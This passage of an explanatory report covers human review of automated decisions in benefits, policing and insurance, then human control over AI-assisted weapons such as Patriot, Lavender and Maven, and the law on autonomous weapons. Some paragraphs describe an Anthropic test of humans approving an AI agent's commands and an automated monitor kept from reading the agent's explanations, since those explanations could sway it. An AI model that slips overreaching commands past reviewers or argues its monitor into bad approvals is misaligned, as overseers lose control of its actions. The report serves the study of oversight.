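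Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal this kind of denial. If that held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 went unchallenged. A system's output can be hard to appeal when a person formally makes the decision. AlgorithmWatch notes that a Catalan prisoner would struggle to contest RisCanvi's output, because judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker.

The argument from dignity, that someone should answer to the person affected, also supports human review only when the review is real. Van Terheyden received a letter signed by a doctor and complained that his care had been "second-guessed by someone with no knowledge of me". An openly automated letter with a quick way to reach an independent doctor might have respected him more.

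Rare but terrible errors are a stronger reason to keep a person in the process. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts a 2022 case in which VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Nobody can know whether a higher score would have saved her, and the article also credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall.

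Counting all errors equally would undervalue review in such cases. Suppose the software assesses 10,000 women and underrates the risk to 10 who are in grave danger. Officers spot 3 of the 10 but also raise 200 other scores needlessly. Review has added far more errors than it removed, but most people would still accept protecting 200 women unnecessarily in order to protect those 3, unless the extra work took officers away from others who needed them more.

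### Remedies

One proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes them look at the file and records how often they first disagreed with the machine. It does not remove automation bias, because participants in the aircraft experiments judged first and wrong advice still led some of them to switch to a wrong answer. It also saves no labour, since the person does the whole job. It suits reviewing refusals of benefits better than reviewing an agent's commands, because the user has no answer to record until the agent proposes something.

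There is better evidence that planted errors measure how carefully people review decisions than that they make people more careful. Anthropic's test exposed a weakness that the 97% approval rate only suggested. Reviewers may also stay more alert if they know to expect errors, but the test did not examine this, because Anthropic planted only one command per session and did not tell testers what it was measuring. Planted errors must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command ran nothing, and a benefits agency would likewise have to keep its planted refusals from reaching real claimants.

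Managers could use such tests to measure each reviewer, but a few planted errors per person give only a rough estimate. If an official catches 8 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Results for a whole office, or for the first and last hours of a shift, would be more reliable and might point to a cause that managers can fix. Counting cleared cases, as Cigna did in a monthly scorecard it sent its doctors, rewards speed. A target for overrides would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by changing results at random.

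Protecting reviewers who override the system should help where fear is the problem, as it was in Poland. An agency could promise not to punish reviewers for overrides made in good faith and for stated reasons, even if they turn out badly. No trial has yet shown how much such a promise changes behaviour, and staff may not believe it until they see a colleague benefit. The promise could also protect prejudiced overrides. Eticas warned that without clear instructions on when to intervene, Spanish officers could bring bias back into the system, so that a woman's score might depend on who filed her case. An agency that makes this promise therefore also needs to check whether some groups receive more favourable overrides than others.

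As with biometric matches, a second reader helps if the two readers make different mistakes. Van Terheyden's second Cigna doctor repeated the first one's conclusion, but the outside doctor did not. Anthropic builds this independence into its automated check by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The check was less accurate on real cases of overreach when it could read the explanations.

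Adding a person to a good automated check may help little, at least for routine commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The second reader in Swedish breast screening, by contrast, is another trained radiologist. If an agency sent only overrides to a second reader, it would add to the extra time that disagreeing with the system already takes. Sending an equal share of accepted results to the second reader would avoid that and also uncover errors the first reader had let through.

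## How much human control is there over weapons that use AI today?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that fire without a person's approval, mainly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars. The most disputed recent uses of AI in war are by Israel in Gaza and by the United States in Iran. Both militaries say people make the decisions, but critics question how closely those people check the software's output.

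The table arranges four kinds of system by what a person still does, from supervising an automatic weapon to approving each target.

| System | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic air-defence gun | Detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | Switches it to automatic and can stop it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Searches an area and dives on a matching radar signal | Chooses the area and type of radar before launch |
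| Drone with an automatic final approach | Follows the target if the radio link fails | Picks the target on a video screen |
| Target-proposing software | Combines data and proposes targets | Approves or rejects each one |

### Air defence on automatic

A missile flying just above the sea can leave a ship's crew well under two minutes to react. Warships therefore carry guns that can fire automatically, such as the Phalanx, which the US Navy introduced in 1980. In automatic mode, its radar finds a fast-approaching object, a computer checks the object's speed and course against set criteria, and the gun fires unless the crew, who are on the loop, stop it.

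Few people object to these guns, because they defend a small area against objects and usually operate far from civilians. But they still sometimes fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, the Phalanx on an American frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

The Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower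 altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent out the signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

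The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been safer. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it.

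The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. In the inquiry's list of causes, "autonomous" operation refers to this isolation from headquarters, not to software firing by itself.

The crew clearly had only one of the five conditions for a real review, the authority to refuse. They had little time and too little information. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms, and it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was wrongly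 classified.

After this shooting, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch, so Patriot batteries kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. This precaution failed on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and the first available one did. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

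US Central Command, which ran the war, instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If so, three groups made the same error, as reviewers can when they all rely on the same unclear evidence. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

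The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It almost certainly destroyed them all, and it prevented any damage or deaths from them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft, although two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate per flight. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. An earlier Army briefing went further and advised crews to run the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

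People make the same kind of mistake without automatic firing. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Human approval can also be too slow. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but Iraq fired no more of them.

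According to Hawley, American rules had long required "positive human control" of automated weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A general described the difficulty of supervision to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still supports automatic fire against a mass of incoming missiles, because having to approve each shot would overwhelm the operators.

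Friendly aircraft are still at risk. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, killing no one. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that many observers suspected a Patriot battery, but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. In December, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without specifying the weapon. Nothing published so far shows whether automation played a part.

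### Radar hunters and drones that lose their link

The Israeli Harpy can circle for hours and attack a radar that matches its target profile without anyone approving that particular target. It meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, although it dates from the 1980s. A related munition, the Harop, can send video to an operator who picks the target, so similar-looking weapons can leave very different decisions to people.

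For several years, the best-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people concerned Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that government-aligned forces had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted those troops down. It said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

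The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. One may have chosen and hit a person by itself there, but this is unproven. The report describes no such strike and does not explain how the panel knew which mode the weapons were in. The manufacturer, STM, later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it, and image-recognition software keeps the drone pointed at it. Because the operator selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under most definitions, even though nobody can call it back in its last seconds.

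It is less clear how often drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons there. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets without an operator, but Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how people see Russian weapons. Reuters (2026) used the more cautious term "semi-autonomous" for AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. These descriptions are compatible with the experts' statement in August that they knew of no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people, because a drone that picks out a tank by itself is an autonomous weapon used against a vehicle.

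Livingstone (2026) interviewed several Ukrainian manufacturers for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, and all of them told Military Times that they left the final decision to strike to a person. Companies have a commercial reason to sound responsible, and soldiers may use or modify a drone in ways its maker did not intend. But manufacturers may also have a practical reason for caution. One developer said that automatic targeting would find fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. If the developer is right, fully automatic targeting is not yet very useful against a hidden enemy.

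### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about software that proposes targets concern the Israeli army. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

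The sources said officers did not have to check why Lavender had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said in an extract published by Longreads (2024) that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly approved general use of the lists after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

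If that error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them belonged to neither group. The check the officer described could remove a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it could not detect a man with no link to Hamas. In terms of the earlier formula, reviewers would have caught almost none of the errors. The short check also explains how a small staff could keep up. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours. These figures are illustrative, because the army did not authorise an attack on everyone Lavender marked.

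The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told The Guardian, which also reported the officers' accounts, that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm from each strike.

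Both sides agree that a computer system compiled intelligence on individuals, but they disagree about whether it scored people and whether officers verified the results. Written rules requiring an independent check would not refute the officers' accounts, because the officers were describing what they did in practice.

Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. They had said that commanders could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one low-ranking militant. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This makes their account of how permissive the rules were more credible, but it does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds or the 10% error rate.

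According to The Conversation, +972 has described two other Israeli systems. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts the military when someone marked by Lavender returns home, often to his family. If these accounts are accurate, an officer might wrongly approve a name, and a second system might then direct the strike to a house full of relatives.

### Maven and the war in Iran

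The United States has been more open about its use of AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications, and lets staff plan strikes in one program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

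Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his staff used AI but did not name a system. According to DefenseScoop, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds.

Accounts differ on how much the software proposes. The Decoder summarises press reports that Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. But according to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

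A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though individual decisions could have taken longer because many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets months earlier. If checking a target against fresh evidence took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 250 analysts working eight hours each. Without enough analysts, commanders would have to strike fewer targets or check them less carefully.

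In the worst known error, on the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to an adjoining Iranian naval base. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a tool that had no link to the military's official target database. The satellite images in use were seven years old.

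Officials at first played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Such a reviewer is in the same position as the benefits official who never sees the late medical form.

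In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If they are right, people dismissed a correct warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

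In September, Bloomberg cited officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon review as saying that overreliance on AI had contributed to the Minab school strike, along with faulty intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus's statement that a human made the final decision was his belief, not the result of an inquiry.

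The deaths, the old images and the building's use as a school are well established. The claims that Maven recommended the site and that people relied too heavily on AI come from unnamed officials, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility when the reports appeared. Even if Maven recommended the site, a person could have approved it in good faith based on the same bad data.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This may help, because software can compare old and new satellite photographs of thousands of sites and mark changes, such as a new wall, that an analyst can quickly check. Software is less reliable at identifying objects. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate,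 compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Military Times. Newer versions may be more accurate.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that people might be unable to keep up with them. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

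### Why target software is not an autonomous weapon

Neither Lavender nor Maven fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because neither applies force and an officer approves each target, however briefly. The draft UN text also concerns systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

Oddly, this makes Harpy, which attacks radars, an autonomous weapon, but not Lavender, which according to +972 marked tens of thousands of people for possible attack.

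There are reasons to keep the definition narrow. If it included all software that influences targeting, it would cover digital maps and ordinary databases, and states would be even less likely to accept it. Inspectors would also struggle to find out how long an officer in a secret command post had looked at a file. But the European data protection rule against token human involvement offers a partial model. Under a similar military rule, an approval would not count if the officer had no evidence beyond the software's output or no realistic chance to reject it.

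### Three ideas of control

The strictest form of human control requires a person to approve each strike. This rule is easy to understand and makes it clear who decided. It doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the Tornado case shows, and it is impractical against a mass of incoming missiles.

A second idea is to set limits in advance. The commander restricts the weapon to certain types of target, a defined area, a fixed time and a maximum number of attacks, but does not choose each target. The ICRC favours such limits for the autonomous weapons it would not ban. The limits make the weapon's effects more predictable, because fewer things can change in 20 minutes over a stretch of desert than in six hours over a town. They also suit a weapon without a radio link. But a civilian object that matches the target type may still be inside the area.

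The United States prefers a more flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a ship's gun may need less supervision than a drone over a city. This standard avoids imposing one rule on very different weapons, but it leaves commanders and defence ministries to judge their own compliance. The earlier requirement for Patriot, positive human control, was similarly open to interpretation, and Hawley found that it had little influence on how the Army built or used the system.

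### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a standard that required more than a person at the controls. In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm caused by weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It proposed three requirements. The people responsible must have enough information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must actively start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

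The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because different groups could interpret it differently. In a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it more precisely. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if the process behind their action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to machines with two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

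Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would not attack a vehicle carrying wounded people, the weapon must behave differently when wounded people are aboard. Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

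The Patriot crew approved the launch that shot down the Tornado, but the system met neither condition well. It responded to the shape of a flight path, but what mattered was whether an Iraqi missile was coming. The crew did not know how broad the system's criteria were, so the decision did not trace to them in the required sense. Perhaps it traced to an engineer or a senior officer who did know, but the inquiries describe nobody who understood both the criteria and the local conditions.

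On this theory, pressing the button does not guarantee that a person has control, and a weapon can be under control even when nobody is watching it. The second possibility troubles many campaigners. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however well their software responds to reasons.

The theory is also hard to turn into law. No weapon responds to every relevant fact, and the two conditions do not specify how many it may miss. If the engineer, the commander and the operator have conflicting reasons, the weapon cannot respond to all of them. An inspector can check whether a drone has an abort function, but would need extensive tests to find out which facts change its behaviour.

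### One drone attack

Suppose a drone operator is looking for an army supply truck on a rural road. Her commander has limited the drone to one strike on a truck of that model, within a five-kilometre stretch of road and a 20-minute period. Local farmers drive the same model. The table applies the three ideas to four versions of the attack.

| What happens | Approval of each strike | Limits set in advance | "Appropriate" judgement |
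|---|---|---|---|
| She marks the army truck, jamming cuts the link, and the drone hits that truck 30 seconds later | Met | Met | Probably met |
| The army truck passes behind a barn, and the drone hits a farmer's truck that comes out | Not met | Met | Depends on whether the commander knew the software could switch trucks |
| She marks nothing, and the drone searches the road and hits the first match | Not met | Met | Depends on how many farmers use the road |
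| Software proposes a truck, and she approves it after three seconds | Met | Met | Depends on how reliable the software is and what she could see |

The limits allow all four attacks, including the one that hits the farmer. The ICRC's stricter version would prohibit the third, because a truck that farmers also drive is not military by nature. Requiring approval of each strike would rule out the second and third attacks but allow the fourth, although three seconds may be too short to tell an army truck from a farmer's. A commander could probably justify any of the four by calling the level of judgement appropriate.

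Tracking also raises a doubt about the first attack. Suppose that, ten seconds after the link fails, the army truck stops beside a school bus. The operator would have called off the strike, but the drone continues because its software follows only the truck. The facts she relied on when she marked the target have changed. This danger is fairly small over 30 seconds, but much greater if the drone can follow a truck for half an hour and strike it in a town. A rule that a person must approve each strike would therefore also need to limit how long an approval lasts.

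## What law and policy limit autonomous weapons now?

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. States may develop, buy and use them if they obey the rules of war that apply to every weapon. Some governments have added their own policies, and one American company tried to add a limit by contract.

### What the law of armed conflict already forbids

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, but customary law, which binds every state, contains much the same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

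Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, even if the weapon is accurate. It is also indiscriminate if the weapon cannot be directed at such an objective, or if nobody can limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. The article also contains the rule of proportionality.

Under the duty of precautions in Article 57, attackers must take "feasible" steps to check a target and minimize civilian harm, including through their choice of weapons and methods. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with one minute to react is required to do less checking than a planner with a week.

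Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result, and no outside inspector checks it. Only a minority of states, including the United States under its own rules, are known to review weapons systematically. Software makes review harder because an update can change what a weapon recognises, and the earlier review may then be out of date.

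The Protocol also repeats the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In cases the treaties do not cover, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Many campaigners argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends both humanity and conscience, and is therefore already unlawful. Some lawyers instead read the clause as a reminder that custom still applies when treaties are silent, or as a guide to interpreting them. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not derive a complete ban from it. The clause seems too vague to ban autonomous weapons by itself, though it gives states a good reason to write a specific rule.

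### A weapon whose effects its users cannot predict

Suppose a loitering munition has a target profile for armoured vehicles. In tests, the profile matches 90% of armoured vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles. An army considers using the munition over a stretch of desert and over a town.

| | Desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 10 | 2,000 |
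| Expected matches with armoured vehicles | 18 | 1.8 |
| Expected matches with civilian vehicles | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of matches that are military | 99% | 8% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but over the town more than nine in ten of its matches would be civilian. A commander who launched the munition there would almost certainly break Article 51, while the desert attack could be lawful. Reviewers under Article 36 should therefore approve the munition only for certain surroundings.

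If the army has tested the munition only in the desert and nobody knows how it behaves among buses and delivery vans, the commander cannot estimate the civilian harm to weigh it against the military advantage. She should not launch it over the town, even though it might work well there. If its users could not foresee its effects in any realistic setting, Article 51 would prohibit its use everywhere. The ICRC therefore regards the ban it supports on unpredictable systems as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

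The law is less clear about weapons that are fairly predictable. None of these articles specifies an acceptable error rate or how long a forecast remains valid. The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem, because it applies when a mistake "becomes apparent", which won't happen for a commander whose munition sends back no information. The text can be read to mean that she has done her duty if she took care before the launch. It can also be read more strictly, to mean that she failed to take a feasible precaution if she could have used a weapon with a video link and an abort button.

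### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States have long argued in the UN talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient if states apply it properly. That law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever technology they use. In their view, a new ban would add little protection against such weapons and might also prohibit weapons that can make the distinction.

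Both governments add that autonomy may reduce civilian harm. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States said that munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves if they find no target, that software can alert commanders to civilians they had overlooked, and that automatic guidance can make a strike more precise. It also said that a robot can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot in self-defence. Russia has argued that highly automated systems can make fewer mistakes than human operators.

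These benefits are plausible, but several do not require a machine to choose its own targets. An operator could still pick the target for a munition that deactivates itself or aborts a strike when it detects a child. The claim about precision needs evidence from particular weapons in particular places, as the desert and town examples show. It has some force where people are too slow to respond, as with Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles.

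The ICRC and Austria, which has led much of the diplomatic effort for a treaty, want new prohibitions and restrictions. They accept that humanitarian law applies but think it leaves gaps, because its drafters assumed that people would make the judgements it requires. Two states can agree on the wording of Article 57 but disagree about whether a commander may leave a munition operating for ten minutes or ten hours after launch, and they may not discover this until someone has died.

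A new treaty could include rules that are easier to apply than existing law. An engineer can establish before a weapon is used whether its target profile represents people, whereas "excessive" harm depends on the facts of each attack. A specific rule could also settle disagreements between states that mean to comply. Defenders of existing law would be partly right to reply that a treaty would need interpreting too, and that a government willing to ignore Article 51 would probably ignore a newer rule.

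### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The two positions are easiest to compare when the target is a person. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacking a fighter who has clearly shown an intention to surrender, or whom wounds have left unable to fight, as long as the fighter commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises the fighter's condition or should recognise it in the circumstances. Article 40 forbids "no quarter", which means ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis.

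A munition might search a trench for people in enemy uniform carrying rifles. One soldier raises his hands with his rifle still slung across his back. Another lies motionless and may be bleeding to death or taking aim. A human attacker could also misjudge both men, particularly from a distance, but could wait for a white flag or respond to a shout. The munition can respond only to signs that its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect.

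A government that considers existing law sufficient would say that the commander must not use this munition where soldiers are likely to surrender or lie wounded. It could add that artillery shells cannot accept a surrender either, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. But a gun crew chooses when and where to fire based on what it knows at the time. The munition attacks each soldier when it detects him, perhaps an hour after anyone last looked at the trench, and the whole unit may have surrendered in that hour.

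The ICRC warns that such attacks may violate the no-quarter rule. Lawyers could disagree, depending on whether they focus on the commander's intention or the method she chose. A commander who hopes the enemy will surrender has not ordered a massacre, but the munition may leave the enemy no way to survive by surrendering.

Existing law protects these soldiers. Applied strictly, it would rule out most uses of the munition against infantry, which is close to what the ICRC's ban would achieve. But existing law relies on each commander to recognise the danger in each attack, often under fire and with little information, while the ban would apply before anyone built the weapon. The case for relying on existing law is much stronger for weapons aimed at radars or incoming missiles, where surrender hardly arises.

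### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and whose current published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop, though people often believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments and was then the responsible Pentagon official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also corrects news reports of an American ban.

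The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch may satisfy the rule, even if the weapon then operates on its own.

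Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. These officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, will stay within the time and area the commander intends, and has been reviewed by lawyers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

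Many weapons do not need that senior approval. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to the systems from the previous section and the munition in the trench.

| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Ship's automatic air-defence gun | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review because operators supervise it and it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack |
| Radar-hunting munition | Autonomous, so it needs senior review |
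| Drone that follows a target its operator marked | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| Munition that searches for soldiers | Autonomous, so it needs senior review, but not banned |
| Software that proposes targets | Probably not a weapon system in itself |

The exemption for defensive weapons does not cover those that select people as targets. The policy also excludes cyber weapons, as did the earlier version, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The last row of the table may matter most in practice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. Officials would then have to consider how well people check the output of a system like Maven before approving it.

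The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so legislators could learn of a change before the public does.

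Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions without replacing them, while the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the main requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. These provisions would partly specify what "appropriate" judgement requires. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for testing by two-thirds. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Congress had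 not passed a final bill by early December.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### China and France

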